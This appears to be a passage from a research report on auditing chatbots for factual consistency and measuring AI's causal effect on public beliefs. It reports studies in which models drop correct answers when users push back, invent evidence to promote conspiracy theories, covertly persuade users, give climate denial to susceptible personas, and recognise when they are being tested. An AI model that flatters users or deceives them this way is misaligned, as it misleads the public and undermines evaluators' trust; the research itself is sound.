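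The requests are more useful as evidence of what people doubt. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4 percent true. X had displayed a Community Note on only 3.3 percent of all the questioned posts, and it cannot display one that confirms a true post. The requests therefore include doubts about true posts, which Community Notes almost entirely misses.

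Yet the 51.4 percent does not show that users question true and false posts equally readily. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 posts are true and 1,000 are false, and that users question 1 percent of the true posts and 9 percent of the false ones. They would question 90 of each, so half of the questioned posts would be true, even though users were nine times as likely to question a false post. The percentage also would not reveal a general rise in doubt. If users became twice as likely to question every post, they would question 180 of each, and the share would still be half.

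Not every request expresses doubt, either. Using a language model to judge the wording, Wack and Warren classed 24.4 percent of the requests as rhetorical or as not really asking anything. Some people tag Grok to mock the person who posted. Others may believe the post and want public confirmation to use against opponents. The verdicts are also limited because they are Grok's own. When the researchers checked a sample with Perplexity, Perplexity's verdicts matched 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false" ones. The number of requests also depends on X's decisions, because X now limits Grok's replies to paying subscribers at busy times.

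A better measure would be the number of sincere requests per million views, calculated separately for posts that independent fact-checkers judge true and those they judge false. If the rate doubled for true posts but stayed the same for false ones, that would be good evidence of growing doubt. If both rates doubled, people might be checking more of everything, and researchers would need a survey to find out whether they also believed less. As in a test with authentic and fabricated items, researchers should also report results by the requester's likely party and by whose side the post favours.

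## Measuring whether AI systems give everyone the same facts

Grok's replies to users on X are public, but most chatbot conversations are private, so researchers cannot collect the answers the way they collect posts. Instead, they audit the systems by asking them questions themselves. Audits can test Matthews's claim that chatbots behave in basically the same way for everyone, and Marchal and colleagues' worry that a personal AI assistant will select different facts for different users.

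### How an audit works

Auditors start with factual questions that have known answers. They ask one system each question many times, changing one thing at a time, such as who the user appears to be, the day, the language, or whether the user disputes the answer. Then they ask other systems the same questions.

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so two identical requests can get different answers. Auditors therefore also need to repeat each question unchanged. If a system gives conflicting answers to two identical requests on 6 percent of questions, and to requests from two different simulated users on 8 percent, the user's apparent identity accounts for only 2 percentage points of the disagreement.

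Agreement and accuracy need separate scores, as they do for people's beliefs. If a system is right on 90 percent of questions for one group of users and 80 percent for another, its answers to the two groups must differ on at least 10 percent of questions. They could differ on as many as 30 percent if the system gets entirely different questions wrong for each group. Auditors should count refusals separately, because a user who gets no answer has not received a false one.

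### Asking as different people

The largest audit of this kind covers 25 language models. In November 2025, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues asked each model for five facts on each of 15 topics, including abortion access, vaccines and the trade deficit (*ConsistencyAI*, 2025). They repeated every request for 100 simulated Americans, drawn from a dataset that matches census figures, and added the person's age, sex, education, occupation and other traits to the question. That made 37,500 requests.

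Software then turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists for every pair of simulated people. The result, called cosine similarity, is close to 1 when two answers mean nearly the same thing. The models averaged 0.856, ranging from 0.672 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.914 for Grok 4. Answers were most consistent on the trade deficit (0.925) and least consistent on housing costs (0.821). Controversy did not predict the ranking well, since answers about the crime rates of illegal immigrants were the second most consistent. Banyas and colleagues suggest that the sources matter more, because the government publishes one standard set of trade figures every month, while housing data come in thousands of versions.

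In the same study, one simulated person also asked each model about genetically modified food 100 times, to separate the effect of the person from random variation. For 20 of the 25 models, answers to different people were less alike than answers to the same person. A stricter measure was the share of organisations and other named things that two answers had in common. For example, an answer naming the FDA, the WHO and the EPA shares two of four names with an answer naming the FDA, the WHO and the Department of Agriculture, so the pair scores 0.5. By this measure, only 14 of the 25 models gave less similar answers to different people, about as many as expected by chance.

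The evidence that these models tell different people different facts is weak. The control covered only one topic, on which models were a little more consistent than average. If Banyas and colleagues compared the control with averages for all 15 topics, the choice of topic would explain part of the difference. The similarity score also depends on style. When asked whether the border with Mexico was secure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave simulated minors simpler answers, including one that compared border documents to a library card, and these differences counted as inconsistency. The score probably also misses some real conflicts, because two answers can be nearly identical except that one puts unemployment at 4.4 percent and the other at 12 percent.

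Some answers differed in their choice of facts. On the same border question, Qwen3-Max, a Chinese model, began some answers with enforcement and others with geography. The simulated people whose answers began with enforcement were 39 years old on average, while those whose answers began with geography were 21. These openings could leave two neighbours with different impressions of the border, but no accuracy score would register the difference because both were true.

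The simulated people in *ConsistencyAI* had demographic traits but no stated political beliefs. The campaign group Global Witness gave its simulated users beliefs, and its report *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025) describes a much more worrying result. According to the news site The Nerve, Grok gave climate denial to users who had expressed doubts about vaccines and COVID-19. Grok was also the most consistent system in *ConsistencyAI*, the audit by Banyas and colleagues. Both results can be true because a model's answers can stay the same across users' ages and jobs but still change with their suspicions. The test with beliefs is more relevant to the shared factual baseline, so an audit should include simulated supporters of each party who mention their views in passing.

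### Asking on different days and in different languages

In October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first results of a repeated audit. Staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Fact-checkers then marked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand, against benchmark answers that the charity published. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The fact-checkers marked the answers for factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

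Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated policies or figures as current, and in a handful of cases they clearly failed on consistency. With 22 questions, changing one answer from right to wrong lowers a chatbot's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, so the audit is more useful for finding kinds of failure than for ranking the chatbots.

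Full Fact was right to score timeliness separately from consistency. If a statistical agency publishes a new unemployment rate on Tuesday, a chatbot should answer differently on Tuesday than on Monday. Auditors need an answer key that records when each answer was correct, or they will penalise a system for updating its answers.

Some chatbots also gave one set of rules for the whole United Kingdom on matters where England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland differ. These answers were uniform but wrong for some users. To test agreement fairly, researchers should specify the place in each question and then check whether, for example, everyone who asks about Scotland gets the Scottish rule.

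NewsGuard, the company behind the Reality Gap Index, audits chatbots every quarter. For its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), analysts tested 11 chatbots in January 2026 on ten false claims from the news, and the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28 percent of the time. The quarterly trend has the same weakness as the Reality Gap Index, which also draws its claims from the news.

Differences between languages are larger and steadier. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and University College London presented a report on how AI models answer climate questions at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. It covered 33 models and tested five of them in 13 languages (Heath, *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, 2026). Accuracy averaged 88.6 percent in English, 83.6 percent in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4 percent in Urdu and 78.3 percent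 in Swahili (Global Issues, *AI gets climate science right*, 2026). By the reasoning above, people who ask in English and people who ask in Swahili get different answers to between 10 and 33 percent of the questions. If two communities in a country each used one of these languages, that could be enough to divide their beliefs about the climate without anyone intending it.

### Disputing a correct answer

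The same report includes the clearest test of sycophancy on factual questions. The researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by presenting fabricated evidence. Every model abandoned correct answers, and accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Some models ended up endorsing the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

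Of the answers that changed, roughly eight in ten did so as soon as the user disagreed. This figure is easy to misread as a share of all answers. If accuracy fell by about 33 points in total, simple disagreement accounted for around 26 of them (0.8 × 33). Claimed expertise and fake evidence added only about 7 more, so users can cause most of the drop without trying hard.

Whether a chatbot gives in to objections matters for the shared baseline because people object more often to facts they find unwelcome. In an invented example, a chatbot's first answer is right 90 percent of the time for everyone, but it abandons a third of the right answers that users object to. Supporters of party A object to one right answer in ten, while supporters of party B, who find more of the facts unwelcome, object to four in ten. A's supporters end up with the right answer on 87 percent of questions and B's on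 78 percent. An audit that checked only first answers would show no difference between the two groups.

Auditors should also challenge wrong answers. A system that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on the UNESCO test, but it wouldn't correct a real mistake when a user pointed it out. Auditors should publish how often the system drops a right answer under pressure alongside how often it corrects a wrong one.

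The models were also weaker on tasks that need judgement. The best scores were 88 to 96 percent on textbook-style questions, but 71 to 77 percent on questions about whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim. Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that the tests drew on nine datasets and 656 questions about climate policy. On questions about whether two policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as their separate effects, the models averaged 33.8 percent, no better than guessing among the three options. Many people now ask chatbots what a study proves, so auditors should include questions about evidence as well as textbook facts.

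### Comparing one system with another

In the autumn of 2026, the American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good published a test of seven AI products on questions voters ask. The products were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's search features AI Overviews and AI Mode. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the nonprofit's researchers had collected 151,872 answers about 63 closely fought races by late October. Answers to questions in English differed significantly from answers to questions in Spanish.

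Questions about voting logistics, such as registration deadlines, suit an audit because each has one official answer. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9 percent of answers on logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent had errors that could mislead a voter, such as by causing them to miss a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. If Claude and ChatGPT faced the same questions, they must have disagreed on at least 23 percent of them.

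Anthropic, which makes Claude, disputed part of this. It said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface, through which programmers send questions directly to a model (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Auditors prefer the developer interface because they can automate thousands of requests, but the public uses the website or the app. Every audit should include a small matched sample from both.

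### What the generation–verification study measured

The "generation–verification gap" in *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) is the difference between how accurately a language model produces a fact when asked for it and how accurately it judges a fact that someone else has stated. The term could also suggest a gap between the number of factual claims AI systems produce and the number people can check, but the study measures neither number. To measure that gap, a researcher would have to estimate how many new claims circulate each month and what share of them fact-checkers get to.

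Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on them. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. When the researchers then changed the facts and continued the training, the models gave the new answer to an open question but still confirmed the old one. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state.

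Commercial models showed traces of the same pattern. GPT 5.4 gave the right score for basketball games from around 2013 about half the time. When a user proposed a score, it accepted 80 percent of correct ones and rejected 88 percent of incorrect ones. At those rates, if two friends disagree about a score and each asks the model to confirm theirs, it will confirm only the correct score in about 70 percent of cases, only the incorrect one in 2 percent, both in 10 percent and neither in 18 percent.

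An audit that uses only open questions would miss cases where a model agrees with two opposing claims. Auditors should ask each question three ways: "What happened to unemployment over the past year?", "Did unemployment fall?" and "Did unemployment rise?" If a system answers yes to both yes-or-no questions, people on each side have a reason to think they have checked their belief. The size of this problem in daily use is uncertain, because Davidson and colleagues tested what models hold in memory, and many chatbots now search the web before they answer.

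In a comparison on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate overall than GPT 5.4. When the two disagreed on an open question and at least one was right, GPT 5.4 had the right answer about 15 percent of the time. That share rose to about 32 percent when the task was to confirm a true statement. People who each consult their favourite chatbot to settle an argument may therefore still disagree.

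### Weighting by real use

A simple average over seven products gives each the same weight, regardless of how many people use it. In an invented example, 80 percent of voters use ChatGPT, 15 percent use Copilot and 5 percent use Claude. The simple average of these three products' error rates in the voting test is about 23 percent, but voters would on average get an error about 13 percent of the time.

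Agreement needs weights too. Let uₖ be the share of users on system k, and dₖₗ the share of questions on which systems k and l give different answers. The chance that two randomly chosen users receive different answers to the same question is

P = Σₖ Σₗ uₖ × uₗ × dₖₗ

Suppose system X has 70 percent of users, system Y has 30 percent, and the two give different answers to 10 percent of questions. Two random users have a 42 percent chance of using different systems (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so on average they receive different answers to 4.2 percent of questions. The figure would be 5 percent with a 50–50 split and just under 1 percent with a 95–5 split.

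This calculation assumes that each system always gives the same answer to a given question. If X and Y each give contradictory answers on 5 percent of questions when two different people ask, this adds 0.49 × 5 + 0.09 × 5 = 2.9 percentage points, for a total of 7.1 percent. When one product dominates the market, variation in its own answers matters more than its differences from rivals.

The 4.2 percent can also hide a partisan divide. If two parties are the same size, and all of A's supporters use X while 40 percent of B's use X and 60 percent use Y, the overall shares are still 70 and 30. But an A supporter and a B supporter receive different answers on 6 percent of questions, while two A supporters never do. This could happen, because fact-checking requests to Grok on the platform X came more from Republicans, and those to Perplexity came more from Democrats. Auditors should calculate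 P within each party and between them.

The weights have to come from surveys, and the sources for them are less reliable than the formula. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a June 2026 Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and says that about four in ten adults use them to search for information. A caption in McQue's report gives the same survey's figure as 42 percent of chatbot users, which would be only about a fifth of adults. If the 4.2 percent applies only when both people search with chatbots, it falls to 0.7 percent for two random adults, assuming four in ten adults search this way, or to 0.2 percent, assuming a fifth do.

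Estimates for elections vary even more. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters in which 15 percent planned to seek political information from chatbots. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites a survey in which two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information. The first figure covers planned use of chatbots, while the second covers past use of any AI. Neither includes people who read an AI summary at the top of a search page without thinking of it as AI. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) similarly says that few voters "knowingly" turn to chatbots for political information. Banyas and colleagues put the reach of Google's AI Overviews at about 2 billion people a month in 2025, so an audit that leaves out these summaries may miss most of what the public sees.

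Ideally, the weights would be based on the number of questions rather than the number of users, since one user may ask ten questions a day and another one a month. They would also reflect which topics people ask about, because an audit made up of disputed subjects will overstate how often users get conflicting answers, just as a poll made up of partisan myths overstates the partisan gap. The companies have this data in their logs, and could publish the share of requests on each topic without revealing anybody's conversations.

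### Real users, memory and shared errors

A simulated user is defined by a paragraph of description, but real people rarely state their age and occupation before asking about housing costs. They reveal themselves gradually, ask leading questions and react to what they read. Banyas and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed questions cannot capture this, and expect that longer exchanges would polarise answers more. Some recent models also recognise when they are being tested, as Davidson and colleagues observed in their own work, so they may answer an auditor differently from the public.

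The effect of memory is even harder to measure, because many chatbots use notes on past conversations in later answers, and an outsider who opens a new account starts with no notes. Auditors could build up a false history over several weeks, but only for a few accounts. A better approach is to recruit volunteers from both parties, perhaps from an existing survey panel, and have them ask the same ten questions from their own accounts on the same day that researchers ask them from blank accounts. The difference between the two sets of answers, minus the usual random variation, estimates how much memory changes the answers. Volunteers would not have to hand over any other conversations.

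AI systems can agree perfectly and all be wrong. Full Fact found that two Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT all described an AI-generated picture of the Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II Moon mission, as real. When Schaul and Duncan had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides, the errors often came from websites that also appeared to be AI-generated. If rival systems read the same inaccurate pages, they will make the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues found that two model families each answered more than 90 percent of stock price questions correctly, but both failed on the same questions more than twice as often as chance would predict.

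A single agreement score would hide how often two systems share the same error and which one is right when they disagree. Suppose that out of 100 questions, systems X and Y are both right on 84, both give the same wrong answer on 6, only X is right on 6, and only Y is right on 4. Their agreement score would be 90%, including the 6 questions they both got wrong.

| | X has 70% of users, Y has 30% | Everyone uses X |
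|---|---|---|
| Two random users get different answers (% of questions) | 4.2 | 0 |
| Answers that are right (%) | 89.4 | 90 |
| Every user gets a wrong answer (% of questions) | 6 | 10 |

If everyone moved to X, disagreement would disappear and accuracy would rise slightly. But the number of questions on which no user gets a right answer would rise by 4 in every 100, and comparing answers with a friend would give users no reason to doubt the wrong ones.

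## Working out whether AI caused a change

Suppose a yearly survey shows the partisan gap on factual statements widening from 15 to 20 points while chatbot use doubles. Audits can show that chatbots gave the two parties' supporters different answers, but not that those answers changed anyone's beliefs. Other events also change factual beliefs, some of them much faster than a new technology spreads.

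### Causes that have nothing to do with AI

Between November 2024 and April 2025, Republicans overtook Democrats in optimism about the American economy. The change of president in January explains this far better than the gradual spread of chatbots. But chatbot use was also growing, so an analyst who looked only at the two trends could easily link them.

Many other things changed in the United States that year. Meta announced in January that it would end its paid fact-checking programme there, Grok was answering users' questions on X by March, and X let AI programs propose Community Notes from September. Comparing surveys from late 2024 and late 2025 would show the combined effect of these changes and the new government. The table lists the main alternative causes and the comparisons that help rule each one out.

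| Rival cause | How it can look like an effect of AI | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Election campaign | Politicians repeat disputed claims for months, and the partisan gap widens | The same months of an earlier election year |
| Change of government | Each party's supporters revise their view of the economy and of federal agencies | Statements that favour neither party |
| Epidemic | Health agencies revise their advice, so the right answers change and trust falls | Topics other than health |
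| War | Governments withhold information, and old footage circulates as new | Countries outside the war with similar AI use |
| Platform policy | Users of one platform see more or fewer corrections | People who do not use that platform |

An analyst can rarely make all of these comparisons at once. There are four broad ways to isolate AI's effect, and each depends on an assumption that the data cannot fully confirm.

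### Following the same people as their AI use changes

A panel survey asks the same people the same questions in every round, so an analyst can see whether their beliefs change when their AI use does. The figures below are invented and show average discernment scores, in points.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started using a chatbot between rounds 2 and 3 | 44 | 46 | 51 |
| Never used one | 44 | 45 | 47 |

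Between rounds 2 and 3, the new users gained 5 points and the others gained 2, which suggests that chatbots added 3. But the new users had already gained one point more than the others before they had a chatbot. If they would have gained that extra point again without one, the chatbot added only 2. This is why a panel needs at least two rounds before people start using AI.

The method assumes that the two groups would have changed at the same rate without AI. This assumption fails if something else affects both people's beliefs and their AI use. Someone who loses faith in newspapers, for example, may start asking a chatbot about the news and also start doubting official figures. The loss of faith caused both changes, but the data would make it look as if the chatbot caused the doubt.

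People also misreport their AI use, partly because they don't always recognise an AI summary at the top of a search page. Suppose 20 percent of a panel took up AI, and 10 percent of both those who did and those who didn't give the wrong answer. Then 26 percent say they took it up, but only 69 percent of them did, as did 3 percent of those who say they didn't. Comparing the two groups by their answers would make a true effect of 3 points look like about 2.

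New users may also differ from other people in how easily AI changes their minds. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk to chatbots that argued for or against a conspiracy theory. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to persuade. An effect measured among early enthusiasts may therefore understate or overstate the effect on people who start using AI later.

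*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week study that recruited 105 people, of whom 67 completed all three sessions and passed the attention checks. In each session, people judged whether four news items were real, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised accuracy on the items under discussion by 21 points on average. But accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because people missed more of the fabricated ones.

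This could mean that people came to depend on the chatbot, but everyone in the study used it. Without a comparison group that judged news items for four weeks with no chatbot, nobody can tell dependence from boredom or fatigue at the end of a 40-minute session. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone talked to the chatbot, fell less, by 6.8 points, which could be chance. The study is decent evidence that people did not learn to spot fakes, but only weak evidence that they got worse at it.

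### Comparing places before and after AI arrives

Sometimes one place gets an AI product before another, or loses it. Suppose a company releases an assistant in half of a country's regions in March and in the rest in September. Between February and August, average discernment rises from 40 to 43 points in the early regions and from 41 to 42 in the late ones. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

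(43 − 40) − (42 − 41) = 2 points

An analyst can compare changes in regions that received an AI product early with changes in regions that received it later. This removes the effect of an election or epidemic that affects all regions equally. The analyst has to assume that the two sets of regions would have changed in the same way without the product, and can check whether they did so in earlier years. The assumption often fails because companies do not choose regions at random. If they start with large cities, any event that matters more in cities will look like an effect of AI.

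The analyst can check a 2-point gain by dividing it by the share of people who took up the product. If only 20 percent of adults in the early regions used the assistant, and it had no effect on anyone else, the average user must have gained 10 points (2 ÷ 0.2). An effect that large from everyday use would be surprising, so the analyst should look for something else that happened in those regions. The study also needs enough regions, because a local scandal affects everyone in a region at once. With only two regions, even 10,000 interviews in each can't separate the assistant's effect from the scandal's.

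Companies often release products nationally or worldwide at once, so there are no late regions to compare. Bans allow comparisons between countries, but they are rare. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in Italy for most of April 2023, when far fewer people relied on chatbots than do now. Outages come without warning, so their timing is unrelated to politics, but they usually last only hours, which is too short for many beliefs to change. They are better for testing what people use when a chatbot is unavailable, such as a search engine, a news site or nothing. This matters because, as Tappin argues, a chatbot's effect depends on what it replaces.

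*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) cites a preliminary before-and-after result in which Renault, Mosleh and Rand linked the launch of the Grok and Perplexity accounts on X to lower use of Community Notes. If the link is causal, people have swapped a correction that needs the agreement of both sides for an answer from one company's model. But the share of notes rated helpful had been declining since May 2024, about ten months before Grok began answering users, so an analyst would have to show that use of the notes had been steady until the launch. The result also doesn't show that beliefs changed, since people could believe the same things after asking Grok as they would after reading a note.

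### Comparing topics

People ask chatbots about some subjects much more than others. If AI is changing beliefs, they should change most on the subjects people ask about, and mainly among the people who ask. The invented example below shows changes in discernment over a year, in points.

| | Chatbot users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects people often ask chatbots about | +5 | +2 |
| Subjects people rarely ask them about | +1 | 0 |

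Users improved by 4 points more on the often-asked subjects than on the others, and non-users by 2 points more. The estimated effect of AI is the difference, 2 points. This design removes the effects of anything that influences users on all subjects, such as a growing interest in the news, and anything that influences everybody on one subject, such as a well-reported change in vaccine advice. It assumes that nothing else affects users' beliefs on the often-asked subjects in particular.

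It also assumes that a conversation about one subject doesn't change beliefs about other subjects, but two sets of experiments suggest otherwise. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that conversations for or against one conspiracy theory also raised or lowered belief in theories that weren't discussed. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) found that people in India who had used a fact-checking chatbot did worse a week later, by about as much on claims the chatbot had never discussed as on claims it had. If a chatbot adds 3 points on the subjects people ask about and 1 point on the rest, this design will find an effect of only 2 points.

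Comparing topics could also test the claim that chatbots bring people together by giving them the same answers. Banyas and colleagues found that AI models were most consistent about the trade deficit and least consistent about housing costs. If uniform answers narrow the partisan gap, it should narrow more among chatbot users than among non-users, and that difference should be larger for the trade deficit than for housing costs. The analyst would need to know how many people ask chatbots about each subject, and the chatbot companies have the best records of that.

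### Assigning AI use at random

Random assignment is the best way to deal with rival causes. If a coin toss decides who uses a chatbot, both groups live through the same election and read about the same war, and they differ only by chance in age, politics and trust. Researchers have to make sure that people assigned to a chatbot use it and that the others don't. If 80 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second use chatbots during the study, researchers have to divide any difference in results between the groups by 0.4, the difference in use, to get the effect on people whose use changed because of the assignment.

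Experiments most often fall short because they don't resemble ordinary use. In a typical study, people talk for a few minutes with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) points out that people must receive a message before they can accept it. Most experiments ensure that participants receive the message and measure only whether they accept it.

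Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

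People who never raised the policy never saw the covert arguments, which probably explains part of the difference. The researchers conclude that survey experiments likely overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force a user into an openly persuasive conversation. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, is consistent with this conclusion. It reports that models told to argue for one side had a large persuasive effect, while models without that instruction had no detectable effect.

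Everyone in the eight-week study had a chatbot, so it can't show how people who use chatbots differ from people who use none. Researchers could test this by paying a random third of a panel to ask a chatbot about the news for two months instead of scrolling a feed, paying another third to avoid chatbots, and leaving the rest alone. All three groups would judge whether the same statements were true or false before and during the two months, and again several months later. Such a study would be expensive, but it would test the predictions of Matthews and of Brady and Finkel far more directly than an experiment with a ten-minute conversation.

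### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

The best-known evidence that AI can strengthen the factual baseline comes from experiments in which chatbots debunk conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explain why. A model restated each theory as one claim. People rated their confidence in the claim from 0 to 100, then discussed it with a chatbot that argued against it.

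In the first experiment, which had 1,290 participants across eight versions, average confidence in the standard version fell from 80.5 to 69.6. In the second, with 903 participants, it fell from 80.5 to 65.9, while it fell only 1.4 points among people who talked to a chatbot about something unrelated. About 23 percent of the believers ended up thinking their theory was more likely false than true, compared with 1.5 percent of the comparison group.

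The researchers changed one feature at a time to find out why the chatbot changed people's minds. The effect persisted when they told people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, or halved the length of the AI's replies. A single tailored message kept about 79 percent of the effect of a full conversation. But when the chatbot had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, confidence fell by only 3.8 points. The experiment could detect only large differences between versions, so warmth or length may matter a little. The result supports Williams's argument that chatbots succeed by patiently answering each person's doubts. It also suggests that many people who believe falsehoods would accept the evidence if somebody gave it to them.

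Chatbots can be just as persuasive when they argue for a conspiracy theory as when they argue against one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table shows how much belief changed straight after the conversation, on the same scale from 0 to 100.

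| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The last three models were allowed to invent evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was too, but it mostly argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points among people whose chatbot was supposed to promote one. So how a company builds a model can determine whether it strengthens or weakens people's belief in such theories. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its power to mislead by about two-thirds and hardly affected its power to debunk. It could still mislead people with true statements by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out context.

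After a second conversation in which an AI told people that the first had misled them and rebutted its false claims, belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately, people had to sit through it, and a company that set out to mislead its users would not provide one.

People were also more careful about what they said in public. The share who said they would post in favour of a theory fell by 24 points after a chatbot argued against it. The share rose by at most 9 points after a chatbot argued for a theory, and that rise could have been chance. Social media posts may therefore reflect the good effects of chatbots more than the bad ones, although the researchers did not track what people actually posted.

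People's politics had no reliable effect on how easily they changed their minds. A chatbot that promoted the same falsehood to everybody would therefore tend to mislead both parties about equally. A chatbot would split the parties only if it gave them different falsehoods or if one party used it much more than the other.

### Fact-checking by chatbots with a political side

He and colleagues tested a milder form of this. They built two fact-checking chatbots on the same model, GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news sites and was instructed to reflect left-leaning principles, and the other was set up the same way with right-leaning sites and principles. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them true, on a five-point scale. They then discussed each headline with a chatbot and rated the headline again.

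Trust in a headline rose by about 1 point when a chatbot correctly called it true and fell by about 0.8 when the chatbot correctly called it false. These changes were much the same whether or not the chatbot shared the person's politics, though trust rose slightly less among people with opposing politics when a true headline suited the other side. When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by about 1 point, roughly as much as it rose after a correct verdict. The same people rated the same headlines twice in one sitting, and some may have simply gone along with the chatbot.

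In the second experiment, people chose their chatbot, and 89 percent of liberals chose the left-leaning one while 64 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. The right-leaning chatbot rated 80 to 86 percent of true headlines as true, and the left-leaning one 88 to 91 percent. Users of the right-leaning chatbot therefore got a wrong or inconclusive verdict on about one true headline in six, compared with about one in ten for users of the left-leaning one.

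Before using the chatbots, liberals and conservatives trusted true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press about equally. Afterwards, in the experiment where people chose their chatbot, conservatives trusted these headlines a little less than liberals did, although both groups had become better at judging the news. The difference could be larger in real life, because He and colleagues made both chatbots use fact-checking sites such as Snopes when they could, and a company that wanted to please partisans might not.

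### How long the effects last

A shared baseline depends on what people still believe weeks after talking to a chatbot. Costello, Pennycook and Rand measured belief immediately after the conversation, but earlier experiments from 2024 using the same method found the effect essentially intact after two months. Effects on other outcomes have mostly been less durable.

Jaidka and colleagues included the comparison group that Rani and colleagues lacked. They randomly assigned about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore to a fact-checking chatbot, a written explanation, a set of links or no help. The false items paired real photographs with misleading captions. The chatbot produced the largest immediate gain in discernment, but the gain was only about 0.1 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th to the 54th percentile. A week later the gain had gone,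 and chatbot users had slipped back relative to people who received no help.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a study of opinions on British political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) contacted people again a month after they had talked to a persuasive chatbot and found that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that chatbots could make people less confident in their views on subjects such as housing and immigration for up to 21 days, but found no sign that chatbots could make people more confident. If the same were true of beliefs about facts, conversations with AI would tend to produce general doubt more easily than they would split people into groups with opposing beliefs.

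Chatbots can also change what people think the other side believes, which matters for common knowledge. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) asked 500 partisans to guess the other party's views on green consumption, then talk for ten minutes with a chatbot playing a typical supporter of that party. Their guesses became 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale. Democrats improved more because they had started with a more exaggerated picture of Republicans. The chatbots were more extreme than real partisans, and they corrected people only because people's guesses were even further off. If the public's guesses improved, the same chatbots could start to mislead people.

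Kim, Seckin and colleagues (*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, 2026) ran a similar experiment with 1,983 people. Talking with a chatbot that posed as a member of the other party and agreed with them made people think the parties were closer on the issue, but it did not change their own positions.

| | Outcome | Straight after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, citing their 2024 experiments | Belief in a conspiracy theory | Large fall | Little changed after two months |
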